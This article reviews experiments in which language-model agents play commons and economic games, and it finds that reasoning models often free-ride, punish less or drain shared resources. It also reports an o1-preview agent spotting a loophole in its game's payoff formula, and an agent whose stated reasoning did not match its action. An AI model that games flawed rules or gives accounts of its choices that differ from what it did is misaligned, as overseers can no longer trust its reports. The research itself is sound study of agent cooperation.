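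Limiting what the leader could take did more to preserve the pool than choosing a newer model. Across the six models, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a "boss", who could take at most $30, and 4.5 under a "king", who had no limit. GPT-5's groups survived every run with the limit and none without it.

### Sharing without talking

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, measured how scarce a resource has to become before agents that cannot talk start to ruin it. Four copies of a model manage households that have spare electricity by day and need more at night. A household that stores its whole surplus still lacks 2.75 kWh a night, so the four together need 11 kWh from a shared reserve. The reserve holds up to K = 60 kWh at full health, and with S kWh in it, it refills each day by

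refill = r × S × (1 − S / K)

The refill is largest, at rK / 4, when the reserve is half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues lowered the rate r in steps, which cut the largest possible refill from 13.75 kWh, more than the households needed, to 9.17 kWh. At 9.17 kWh, the households together had to give up roughly 1.8 kWh a night, or less than half a kWh each, which they could do by switching off flexible demand.

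Each model played ten runs of 24 rounds at each setting. The table shows the reserve gap, which is how far the reserve was below half full on average. The gap is 0 if the reserve never fell below half full and 1 if it was always empty.

| Model | Largest refill 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 10 kWh | 9.17 kWh | 9.17 kWh, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.463 |
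| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.102 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.581 |

All three models preserved the reserve as long as it could cover their needs and drew it down once it could not. At the scarcest setting, 29 of the 30 runs with low reasoning effort ended with the reserve effectively empty. The households then had to buy electricity from the grid, and more than 90% of those purchases came in the second half of the run. More reasoning effort clearly helped only Gemini. For the other two models, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

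Each agent was prompted to keep its own electricity running and was never asked to cooperate, but selfishness alone does not explain why the models drained the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish households would preserve the reserve at every setting if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the models did. The models therefore behaved like impatient, selfish players, although the calculation covers only simple, fixed strategies.

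Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that poor planning, a weak understanding of how the reserve refills and a failure to coordinate could all produce this pattern. The design also made it hard for a norm to form. The agents saw the level of the reserve but not what each of the others had taken, so they could not identify a greedy household and respond to it.

*Theory of Scene* has more direct evidence that coordination was part of the problem. Yuan and colleagues removed the group chat from GovSim and gave all five agents the same mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They varied only the instructions on how to reason, and ran 50 games each with the lake, the pasture and the river. Their survival figures appear to be the average share of the twelve rounds that the resource lasted, so they are not comparable with the 2024 survival rates.

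With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the resource lasted 26.5% of the time. Asking each agent to predict the others' actions and choose the best response raised this only to 32.2%. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest decides to harvest first, and all five agents reach this conclusion because they run on the same model. When agents instead inferred the intentions behind each other's actions, they did worse than with ordinary reasoning and ruined the river in the first round of every game.

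Yuan and colleagues' own method brought the figure to 85.2%. It asks each agent to decide whether the group must divide the resource and, if so, to work out everyone's share and take only its own. Neither the payoffs nor the model changed, so a fixed tendency to take as much as possible can't explain the earlier failures. The instructions supply part of the solution by telling the agents to split a contested resource into shares, but the agents still have to work out how large a share is sustainable.

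A king's failure is harder to attribute to poor coordination, since the king moves last and already knows what everyone else has taken. As with the drained reserve, the agent's choice leaves it worse off later. Greater capability seems to have helped models calculate a sustainable harvest and made them much less likely to take everything from a plentiful lake. It has not reliably led them to use that knowledge when the resource is scarce or when nobody can stop them. Llama-3-70B showed a similar gap in 2024: it could calculate the limit but ignored it at the lake. It is still unknown whether the gap persists in the most capable systems, because none of the four studies included the strongest models available by September 2026.

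## Six economic games: reasoning models give less and often punish less

An agent that thinks ahead has a selfish reason to leave fish in a lake, because it can catch more later. It has no such reason in a single round of a public goods game, so reasoning that helps in a commons might reduce cooperation there. Li and Shirado (2025) tested this in three experiments in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. Models that reasoned before choosing gave less than models that did not in every comparison, though the difference ranged from a few percentage points to nearly the whole amount. They also punished less in most comparisons.

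### Asking GPT-4o to reason first

The first experiment put GPT-4o in a four-player public goods game, where each player either keeps its 100 points or contributes them all to a pot that is then doubled. GPT-4o made this choice 100 times in each condition. When it decided straight away, it contributed in 96% of trials.

Li and Shirado then used chain-of-thought prompting to make GPT-4o write out its reasoning. The model had to list a set number of reasoning steps and then give a conclusion, and it had to try again if the list was the wrong length. It chose the content of the steps. The cooperation rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps and was down to 33% with fifteen.

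In one five-step example, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked through the consequences of contributing and of keeping the points, compared the two, and considered uncertainty. Li and Shirado's early preprint describes the last step as also including "ensure self-interest", which became "maximizing self-interest" in the final version. The prompt has no instruction to pursue self-interest. But a model needs a standard to compare outcomes, and points are the only measure the prompt provides. In this example at least, GPT-4o seems to have made its own points the goal.

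In the other technique, reflection, GPT-4o answered as usual and then received the prompt, "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This cut the cooperation rate by 57.7% relative to the default, to roughly 41%. GPT-4o may have switched partly because a request to answer again can suggest that the first answer was wrong. Li and Shirado ran no control in which it simply answered twice.

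Even a selfish player might have done better by contributing than by keeping the points. The prompt described future interaction as uncertain, because Li and Shirado wanted models to choose as if the game might continue. As in the earlier grim strategy example, contributing earns a player more points overall if another round is likely enough and the others respond to free-riding by withdrawing. GPT-4o had no information about either condition. Li and Shirado treat the number of steps as a measure of how much a model deliberates, not how well, and a model that free-rides after fifteen steps may just have overlooked the possibility of later rounds.

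### Six games and ten models

The second experiment compared ordinary and reasoning models from five developers in six games. Three of the games measure giving:

- In the dictator game, the model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double.
- The public goods game is the same as in the first experiment.

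The other three measure whether a model will bear a cost to punish somebody:

- In the ultimatum game, a partner offers the model part of 100 points, and the model names the smallest offer it would accept. If it rejects the offer, both get nothing.
- In second-party punishment, the model learns that it gave 50 points to a partner who gave nothing in return. It can pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner.
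- In third-party punishment, the model sees one player gain 30 points by making another lose 50. It can pay the same price to punish the taker.

Each model played each game 100 times. In the table, the ordinary model's result comes before each arrow and the reasoning model's comes after it. The dictator and ultimatum columns show average points out of 100, and the other columns show the number of trials in which the model cooperated or punished.

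| Models compared | Dictator: points given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: contributed | Ultimatum: smallest offer accepted | Second-party: punished | Third-party: punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 10.0 → 6.8 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash → Flash-Thinking | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 9.2 → 7.6 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
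| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 10.0 → 21.9 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 20.1 → 22.1 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 50.0 → 9.9 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 27.5 → 21.2 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

GPT-4o and o1 behaved very differently in the two social dilemmas. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, while o1 cooperated in 16. GPT-4o also punished more often in the third-party punishment game, 98 times compared with 59 for o1. Across the games, o1 took an average of about 26 seconds to respond, and GPT-4o took less than 2.

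The first three rows compare separate models, which may differ in more than their reasoning. Li and Shirado assume that two models released by one developer within months of each other share most of their training data and design. The last two rows don't depend on that assumption, because each compares one model with its thinking mode off and on. These two rows also show the smallest and largest changes among models that had cooperated at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 100 to 96 in the prisoner's dilemma, while Qwen3-30B went from 100 to 0. Later experiments switch thinking on and off in a wider range of models.

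All 100 trials of each game used the same wording, so they give a precise estimate of how a model responds to that prompt, but not of how it would respond to a different description of the same game. The order of the answers was also fixed. In the four games with two options, Option A always counted as cooperation or punishment, so a tendency to pick the first option could be mistaken for either. Li and Shirado acknowledge this possible bias, but it can't explain all the results. GPT-4o chose Option A in only 13 second-party trials, and DeepSeek-V3 chose it in only 3 prisoner's dilemmas. The dictator game has no lettered options, and there too every reasoning model gave less than its ordinary counterpart.

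### Claude, DeepSeek and the limits of the pattern

With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, down from 100, and contributed in 93 of 100 public goods games, down from 99. Both drops are statistically significant but small, so reasoning at length before a decision doesn't have to lead to free-riding. However, Claude's average gift in the dictator game fell from 41 points to 32.

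DeepSeek-V3 is an exception of the opposite kind, an ordinary model that cooperated in just 3 prisoner's dilemmas and 23 public goods games. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, therefore had little room to cooperate less. Evidently a model can free-ride without reasoning training. But DeepSeek-V3 never let the lake collapse in Curvo and colleagues' GovSim runs, so a model can manage a commons well and still refuse to contribute to a shared pot.

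"Greed" is also an odd description of what o1 did in the dictator game. A dictator gets nothing back for its gift, so the selfish choice is to give zero, and finding it takes no reasoning. But o1 gave nothing in only 16% of trials. Its average gift of 42 points and the spread around that average match what an even split in all the other trials would produce. Yet o1 withheld its points in 80% of public goods games, where it would have got back part of its contribution.

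Caution would explain this better than greed. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, a player who gives can end up worse off than one who doesn't, whereas a dictator controls the outcome and can make it equal. This explanation doesn't fit every model, since Qwen3-30B with thinking on gave away only 10 points on average as dictator. Li and Shirado did not test the explanation, but an experimenter could by telling the model that the other players have already contributed.

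The results on punishment are less consistent. All five reasoning models punished less in the second-party game, where the model itself was the victim. In the ultimatum game and the third-party game, where the victim was a stranger, the reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Qwen were also more lenient, although for OpenAI and Google the differences in the ultimatum game could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with thinking on demanded larger offers than their ordinary counterparts and paid to punish the taker in all 100 third-party trials. DeepSeek-R1 did this despite never cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, so in these games a model can enforce a cooperative norm without following it.

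Even without reasoning, GPT-4o punished in 98 trials when someone else was the victim but in only 13 when it was the victim itself. The drop from 13 to o1's 4 in the second-party game is therefore weak evidence of a loss of norm enforcement, because GPT-4o rarely punished in that game to begin with.

### How free-riding spread in mixed groups

Free-riding might be the better strategy in a single round, so Li and Shirado also had groups play for ten rounds. They tested all five possible mixes of GPT-4o and o1 agents in groups of four, running each mix 100 times. Every agent received 100 new points each round, then learned how many of the others had contributed and how much it had earned. The agents did not know how many rounds there would be.

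Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, against 740 for all-o1 groups. These totals appear to count only what a group gained on top of the points it was given. Each contribution of 100 points adds 100 to the group's wealth, so four agents that contribute in all ten rounds gain 4,000. Four agents that contribute 20% of the time, as o1 did, gain about 800. If the 4,000 points handed out over the game are included, the GPT-4o groups finished with about 1.7 times as much as the o1 groups, instead of five times.

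In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, at least in the early rounds. A single o1 agent that free-rides on three contributors ends the round with 250 points, while each contributor ends with 150. If two o1 agents withhold their points, the two contributors get back the 100 they each contributed. If three withhold, the one contributor gets back 50.

GPT-4o started at about 95% cooperation in these groups and then cut back, more steeply when there were more o1 agents. It could not fine a free-rider or leave the group, so its only response was to stop contributing. If one of three contributors stops, the other two get 100 points each instead of 150, which gives them less reason to continue. Free-riding by one or two agents can therefore spread to agents that began by cooperating.

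GPT-4o also had some influence on o1, whose agents contributed somewhat more over time when they played with GPT-4o but stayed at about 20% in o1-only groups. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5%, halfway between the two models' usual rates, and settled below 50%. The influence of o1 was stronger, but the overall decline was modest because the two models moved towards each other.

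GPT-4o became less cooperative in mixed groups, which also shows that its cooperation depended at least partly on what the others did. The o1 agents did not free-ride unconditionally. Li and Shirado also found that o1 contributed somewhat more in a single round when it started with more points.

Over the ten rounds, each member of an all-GPT-4o group gained about 983 points, while a lone free-rider would have gained 1,500 if its three partners had always contributed. But the partners cut back, and Li and Shirado conclude that this eroded any advantage o1 had over members of an all-GPT-4o group. Their simulation used only these two models. Claude with thinking on, which had almost always contributed in the single round, might not have caused the same decline in contributions.

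### Do people also become selfish when they think?

Li and Shirado borrowed their title from *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), in which Rand, Greene and Nowak reported ten studies with human participants. People who decided faster cooperated more. Rand and colleagues proposed an explanation that they later called the social heuristics hypothesis. In their account, most everyday dealings are repeated, so cooperation tends to benefit people and becomes a habit that they bring into the laboratory. When they stop to think, they realise that they will play the game only once and can gain by keeping the money.

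*The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) states the idea mathematically. Intuition leads people to a Nash equilibrium of the everyday game that the experiment resembles, which may be repeated and have different payoffs. Deliberation leads them to an equilibrium of the game they are actually playing.

People who decide quickly may differ from slow deciders in other ways, so Rand and colleagues also controlled how long people had to decide. In one experiment, students could contribute up to $4 to a pot that was doubled and shared among four. Some had to decide within ten seconds, and the rest had to wait at least ten. Among those who kept to their time limits, the hurried students contributed 15.31 percentage points more.

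But the comparison left out the many hurried students who had missed the deadline. This removes slow deciders from the hurried group but not from the other. If people who decide quickly are more generous anyway, the two groups will differ even if hurrying doesn't affect how much anyone gives.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. When they included everybody, the hurried participants contributed practically the same as the others (0.37 percentage points less). Leaving out those who missed their time limits produced a gap of 10.37 points, much as one would expect from selection. But about two thirds of the hurried group took longer than ten seconds, so the analysis of everybody could have missed an effect of quick decisions.

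*The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) pooled 82 experiments that used time limits, distracting tasks and other methods to make people rely on intuition. It found no sign that experiments with better compliance produced larger effects. Contributions rose by 2.19 percentage points on average, but this rise came entirely from six experiments that asked people to rely on emotion over reason. Without those six, there was no detectable effect. Capraro warns that such instructions may lead people to make the choice they think the experimenter regards as intuitive.

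The hypothesis still has some support. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) reports that time pressure increased cooperation. It describes this as the first such result from researchers unconnected with the original group, after 12 studies by independent groups had found no positive effect.

The comparison with people is even weaker for punishment. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024) better supports the view that people need time and thought to punish a defector at their own expense than the view that they do so by intuition. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2021), people who did a second mental task at the same time punished and cooperated less. If models resembled these participants, o1 should have punished more than GPT-4o.

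The effect of thinking may also depend on the type of dilemma. *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (2021) compares provision dilemmas, in which people build up a common good, with maintenance dilemmas, in which they preserve an existing one. The two have equivalent payoffs, yet deliberation increased free-riding in provision dilemmas and cooperation in maintenance dilemmas. The public goods game is a provision dilemma and a fishery is closer to a maintenance dilemma, so models may show the same difference as people. None of Li and Shirado's six games is a maintenance dilemma, and GovSim differs from those games in too many other ways for a comparison to test this.

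Even if the human hypothesis were well established, it would not explain why models behave this way, because people's cooperative habits supposedly come from years of dealing with the same people, which a language model has not had. Li and Shirado caution that models need not follow human patterns, and that a model could just as well be greedy at first and generous after reflection. One of their two guesses about why the opposite happened is that developers train chat models on human feedback, which rewards helpful and considerate answers, so quick answers tend to be generous. This is plausible for GPT-4o, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V3's quick answers in the prisoner's dilemma were almost always selfish.

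Their second guess is that reasoning techniques grew out of competitive tasks such as poker, in which one player's gain is another's loss, and that reasoning models have carried over this approach. In the final version, they extend the argument to board games and academic exams. Exams are a poor example, because one model can answer correctly without making anyone else worse off. Competitive training of reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o became much less cooperative in the first experiment when only its prompt had changed.

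## Public goods with rewards and punishments: reasoning models free-ride

In Li and Shirado's ten-round game, agents could respond to a free-rider only by withholding their own contributions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents pay to reward or punish individual members. The reasoning models again contributed less than the ordinary ones, but only one of them free-rode most of the time in repeated runs. Another punished so heavily that its agents ended up poorer than if none had contributed or punished.

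### Two groups and two kinds of sanction

Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chooses between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its group's pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among that group's members.

If all seven agents join the same group and contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A lone free-rider keeps its 20 tokens and gets a seventh of the multiplied pot of 192, for a total of about 47. Each of the six contributors gets about 27. An agent gets back 0.23 of each token it contributes, compared with half in the earlier four-player example.

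Every agent then receives another 20 tokens. In the sanction-free group, agents keep them. In the sanctioning group, agents see what each other member contributed and can spend some of the new tokens to reward or punish other members. Each token spent on a reward adds 1 token to the recipient's payoff, and each token spent on a punishment takes 3 away.

The lone free-rider gained 15.4 tokens by not contributing. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, the free-rider loses 18 tokens and would have done better to contribute. If only five punish it, the free-rider loses 15 and still comes out 0.4 tokens ahead. Each contributor has an incentive to save its own token and let the others punish, a problem known as second-order free-riding.

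Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, whereas each punishment token destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Averaged over all seven agents and counting the second 20 tokens, the payoff for a round is therefore

average payoff = 40 + 0.6 × (average contribution) − 4 × (average number of punishment tokens given)

This comes to 52 tokens if everyone contributes fully and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody does either.

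The agents cannot talk to each other. Each one sees its own last five rounds, including the reasons it gave for its choices, and an anonymous record of what everyone in both groups did. The software renumbers the agents every round, so they can't follow a particular free-rider from one round to the next. The prompts give the current round number but not the total number of rounds.

### Contributions, free-riding and earnings

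Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding and one of 15 or more as high. They ran each model five times, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning effort, which they could afford to run only once. The payoffs in the table include the second 20 tokens.

| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Free-riding (%) | High contributions (%) | Chose sanctioning group (%) | Punishments per reward | Mean payoff per round |
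|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 92 | 100 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 | 83 | 59 | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 77 | 98 | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 53 | 98 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30 | 66 | 70 | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 11 | 100 | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 | 0 | 43 | 0.22 | 43.7 |
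| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51 | 44 | 48 | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 24 | 28 | 0.60 | 39.8 |

All four ordinary models contributed more than any reasoning model, though GPT-4o contributed only about one token more than o3-mini at high effort. The reasoning models differed in how often they free-rode. The o1 models did so in more than half of their decisions, but o3-mini did so rarely at low effort and never at medium. Its agents mostly contributed about half of what they had, which is neither free-riding nor full cooperation.

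Earnings don't follow contributions closely. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o but earned almost 7 tokens less per round. It also earned less than o1-preview. Without punishment, GPT-4o-mini's contributions would have produced an average payoff of 48.9 tokens, but it earned 41.4. Under the published rules, only punishment can explain the difference. GPT-4o earned almost exactly what its contributions should have produced.

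The gap was largest for o3-mini at high effort. Its contributions should have brought each agent 47.5 tokens per round, but it earned 37, which implies that each agent spent between two and three tokens per round on punishment. By these figures, the group's sanctions destroyed more tokens than its contributions had created. The ratio of punishments to rewards does not show this loss because it does not measure how many sanctions the agents handed out.

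### Four patterns over fifteen rounds

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns by how their contributions changed. The four ordinary models were "increasingly cooperative". One Llama agent, for example, contributed 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and all 20 by the sixth.

Only o1-mini was "increasingly defecting": its contributions fell towards zero and its agents left the sanctioning group. One agent joined that group in the first round, contributed 10 tokens and, by its own account, finished the round with a loss of 10.7 because others had punished it. It then moved to the sanction-free group, contributed nothing and was still free-riding in the tenth round. So the agent's free-riding was partly a response to being punished for contributing half of its tokens.

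At low and medium effort, o3-mini showed "no change". In one medium-effort run, all seven agents joined the sanctioning group and contributed 10 tokens in every round, without rewarding or punishing anyone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe this as rigid rule-following and say that the agent took no account of the game ending in round 15, but the prompts had not told it that the game was about to end. Not every medium-effort run can have gone this way, because a group that contributes 10 tokens each and never punishes earns 46 per round, and the average was 41.5.

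The last pattern, "unstable", covers o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, the two settings that were run only once. One o1-preview agent left the sanctioning group in round 4 for what it called a guaranteed 40 tokens, and by round 9 it was arguing for going back. One run per model is not enough to tell whether such swings are typical.

In round 14, an o1-preview agent also noticed a flaw in the game. If it were the only member of the sanctioning group, the formula in its prompt would multiply its contribution by 1.6 and return the full amount to it. Contributing 20 tokens would then earn it 32, so it would face no dilemma. The human experiment that inspired this design had prevented this by giving a lone member 20 tokens and no decision to make.

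### People punished, models rewarded

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published that experiment in *Science* in 2006. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports that 84 people played for 30 rounds in groups of twelve, with the same multiplier and the same sanctions. At first only 37% joined the sanctioning group, and its members punished so much that they earned less than the people outside it. From the fifth round on, however, high contributors in the sanctioning group earned more than free-riders in the other group, and by the last round 93% of participants had joined the sanctioning group.

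Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare Llama's average contribution of 18.7 tokens with 18.3 for people, and conclude that the best models match human cooperation. But the human average covers only people in the sanctioning group, and those in the sanction-free group contributed an average of 2.9. The models' averages cover agents in both groups. Because o1-mini and o1-preview often chose the sanction-free group, the comparison exaggerates how far they fell short of people. The mismatch makes little difference for Llama, whose agents almost always chose the sanctioning group.

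Human groups also vary. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, and five laboratories confirmed the original result by all their criteria. In the last round, members of the sanctioning group contributed an average of 19.8 tokens in Zurich but only 10.7 in Valencia. GPT-4o's average over the whole game, 13.7, is between the two.

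Human participants in the 2006 experiment gave 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the models understand deterrence. However, the ordinary models' groups contained no free-riders, so their agents had little to punish. In round 13, a Llama agent explained that the power to sanction was worth keeping even though nobody had used it yet. To find out whether the Llama agents would punish a free-rider, an experimenter would have to plant one among them. GPT-4o gave almost no punishments here, but in Li and Shirado's experiment it nearly always paid to punish a stranger's offence.

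The results also don't show that rewards kept the models' contributions high. In the human experiment, Gürerk found that people raised their contributions by about 0.44 tokens for each punishment token they had received in the previous round, while rewards had no significant effect. When he and his colleagues offered people a group with rewards but no punishment, cooperation in that group started fairly high and then decayed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't run the game without rewards, so Llama's agents may have contributed just as much without them.

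The reasoning models do seem willing to punish. All except o3-mini at medium effort joined the sanctioning group less often than the ordinary models did. But o1-mini, and o3-mini at medium and high effort, gave more punishments per reward than any ordinary model. In o1-mini's groups, where free-riding was common, this punishment did not produce the recovery seen among people.

One possible reason is that human groups are mixed. Gürerk attributes the success of the sanctioning group to a minority who, from the start, contributed a lot and punished free-riders at a cost to themselves. They made up at least 13% of participants, or one or two people in a group of twelve. New members then tended to do the same. A group of seven copies of o1-mini may start with no such minority. Testing this would require groups that combine different models.

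Another possible reason is that model agents sometimes punish the wrong members, as o1-mini's agents may have done in the first round. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5, in a four-player public goods game with and without punishment. Each punishment point again cost 1 token and removed 3. In comparable human experiments, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among the Qwen agents, it lowered them at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

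At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. People sometimes punish high contributors too, often in revenge for an earlier punishment, but the Qwen agents' punishments were almost unrelated to those they had received in the previous round. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, tended to punish low contributors, but its contributions didn't rise. Teo treats these results as secondary because they show no steady trend with size, and the work is still a draft. The results do show that the option to punish can fail to support cooperation even when agents use it.

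### The reasons that agents gave

The agents had to justify each decision. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort these justifications into 15 types, such as "cooperative argument", "payoff maximization" and "Nash equilibrium strategy". A justification could belong to several types.

When deciding how much to contribute, the increasingly cooperative models used a cooperative argument 91.5% of the time, compared with 28.1% for o1-mini. That model appealed to free-riding in 28.3% of its justifications and to equilibrium reasoning in 35.9%, compared with 0.1% and 3.6% for the increasingly cooperative models. One o1-mini agent in the sanction-free group wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

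Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contrast pro-social reasoning with self-interested calculation, but the cooperative models also cited their own payoff in 84.5% of their contribution decisions. One Llama agent justified contributing all 20 tokens as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, it would get back fewer than 5 of those 20 tokens from the pot, so contributing would raise its own payoff only if rewards or the others' later contributions made up the loss. The agent did mention possible rewards. It may also have assumed that whatever is good for the project is good for each member, a mistake that public goods games are designed to expose. If ordinary models cooperate partly because of this mistake, better arithmetic could make them less cooperative even if their goals stayed the same.

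The coding can't settle the matter, because a justification may not reflect how the model reached its decision. One o1-preview agent explained why it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10. GPT-4o classified only the short explanation in the final answer, because OpenAI doesn't reveal the full chain of thought of its o1 models. And an agent that contributes nothing and accurately describes what it is doing will almost automatically be coded as citing free-riding, so the label restates the behaviour instead of explaining it.

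The classification itself has problems. GPT-4o judged text from a set of models that included GPT-4o. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mention manual checks but rely on earlier studies for evidence that such labels agree with human judgement. Many of the percentages they give without a margin of error are identical for two or three of the four patterns, which would be unlikely if they had measured each pattern separately. The figures quoted above for the cooperative models and o1-mini do have margins of error, and the gaps between them are too large to be due to chance. But o1-mini was the only model in its category, so its figures describe that model and not reasoning models in general.

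### How far the headline holds

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues checked whether the contrast between Llama and o1-mini depended on the details of the game. They changed the multiplier, the cost and effect of punishment, and the number of tokens, and rewrote the prompt as a story about a community project. Llama contributed between 86% and 95% of its tokens in every version, while o1-mini contributed between 7% and 50%.

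These checks support the difference between the two models, but each was a single run, so the changes within o1-mini's results mean little. Its contributions were lowest at the highest multiplier, 2.5, where an agent loses least by contributing. Its free-riding fell from 69% to 46% with the story prompt, but that prompt also put the choice before the reason, reversing the original order, so the wording may not have caused the drop. None of the checks included o3-mini or o1-preview or varied how much a model reasoned.

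Only the comparison between o3-mini's three settings did so, and there the average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and 12.6. This is the reverse of what the study's title, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, would suggest. But payoffs fell, from 43.7 tokens to 41.5 and 37. At high effort, the agents made few of the middling contributions seen at low effort. Two thirds of their contributions were high and nearly a third were free-riding. They also seem to have punished far more. The high setting had only one run, so its results could reflect one quarrelsome group.

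The comparison between ordinary and reasoning models uses more runs but is harder to interpret. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the ordinary ones came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The gap in contributions remains when only OpenAI's models are compared, but those models differ in size and training. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would have made a closer pair, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not test R1.

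The ordinary models also reasoned before choosing. The prompt told every agent to "reason deeply" about which group to join, and the required format put its reasons before its decision. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 never free-rode here, unlike in Li and Shirado's single-round game, where asking GPT-4o to reason step by step sharply cut its cooperation and DeepSeek-V3 usually free-rode. Repeated rounds and the prospect of sanctions may have given both models a reason to contribute, but the two experiments also differ in their wording and in the amounts an agent could give.

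## Sharing information when helping costs nothing

A model may free-ride in a public goods game because it has calculated that it loses money on every token it contributes. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether models still fail to help without that incentive. They told each agent to maximise the whole group's revenue and let agents share information at no cost to the sender. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 79% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, but OpenAI's o3 finished 17%.

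### Ten agents and a hundred pieces of information

Ten copies of one model work at an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The game has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales, and each agent starts with its own set. Every agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces chosen at random. If the pieces are split evenly at the start, each agent holds ten, so it usually lacks at least three of the four that a task needs.

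On its turn, an agent can request pieces from others, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes. A public directory shows who holds what, and an agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. Each task pays $10,000 to the agent that submits it, which then gets a new task. So

payoff of agent i = $10,000 × (number of tasks that i submits)

and the group's revenue is the sum of all ten payoffs.

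If agent A sends agent B the last piece of information B needs for a task, B can earn another $10,000, which raises the group's total by the same amount, while A neither gains nor loses. A selfish agent would be indifferent, and an agent that follows the prompt would always send the information. Withholding it makes sense mainly for an agent that wants to finish ahead of the others, because it keeps their earnings down. An agent can also send a false value, which halves what the recipient earns for the task and costs the sender nothing.

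Yadav and colleagues use the average result of a simple program as the ceiling on performance. The program requests every missing piece, answers every request truthfully and submits each task as soon as possible. Agents move once per round, so a task normally takes two rounds, one to request the pieces and one to submit. Twenty rounds therefore allow ten cycles, in which ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks. The program averaged 204, slightly more because copies of the pieces spread over time, leaving agents with fewer to request.

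### Capability ratings did not predict the results

Yadav and colleagues ran each model five times. The table's first three columns of figures describe the normal game, and the last two describe versions in which software either makes all the requests or answers them all. The share of requests answered can exceed 100% because it includes pieces that agents sent without being asked.

| Model | Tasks finished (% of ceiling) | Requests answered (%) | Ready tasks submitted (%) | Tasks finished, automatic requests (% of ceiling) | Tasks finished, automatic replies (% of ceiling) |
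|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 108.1 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 87.7 | 89.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 94.6 | 95.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 52.0 | 89.6 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
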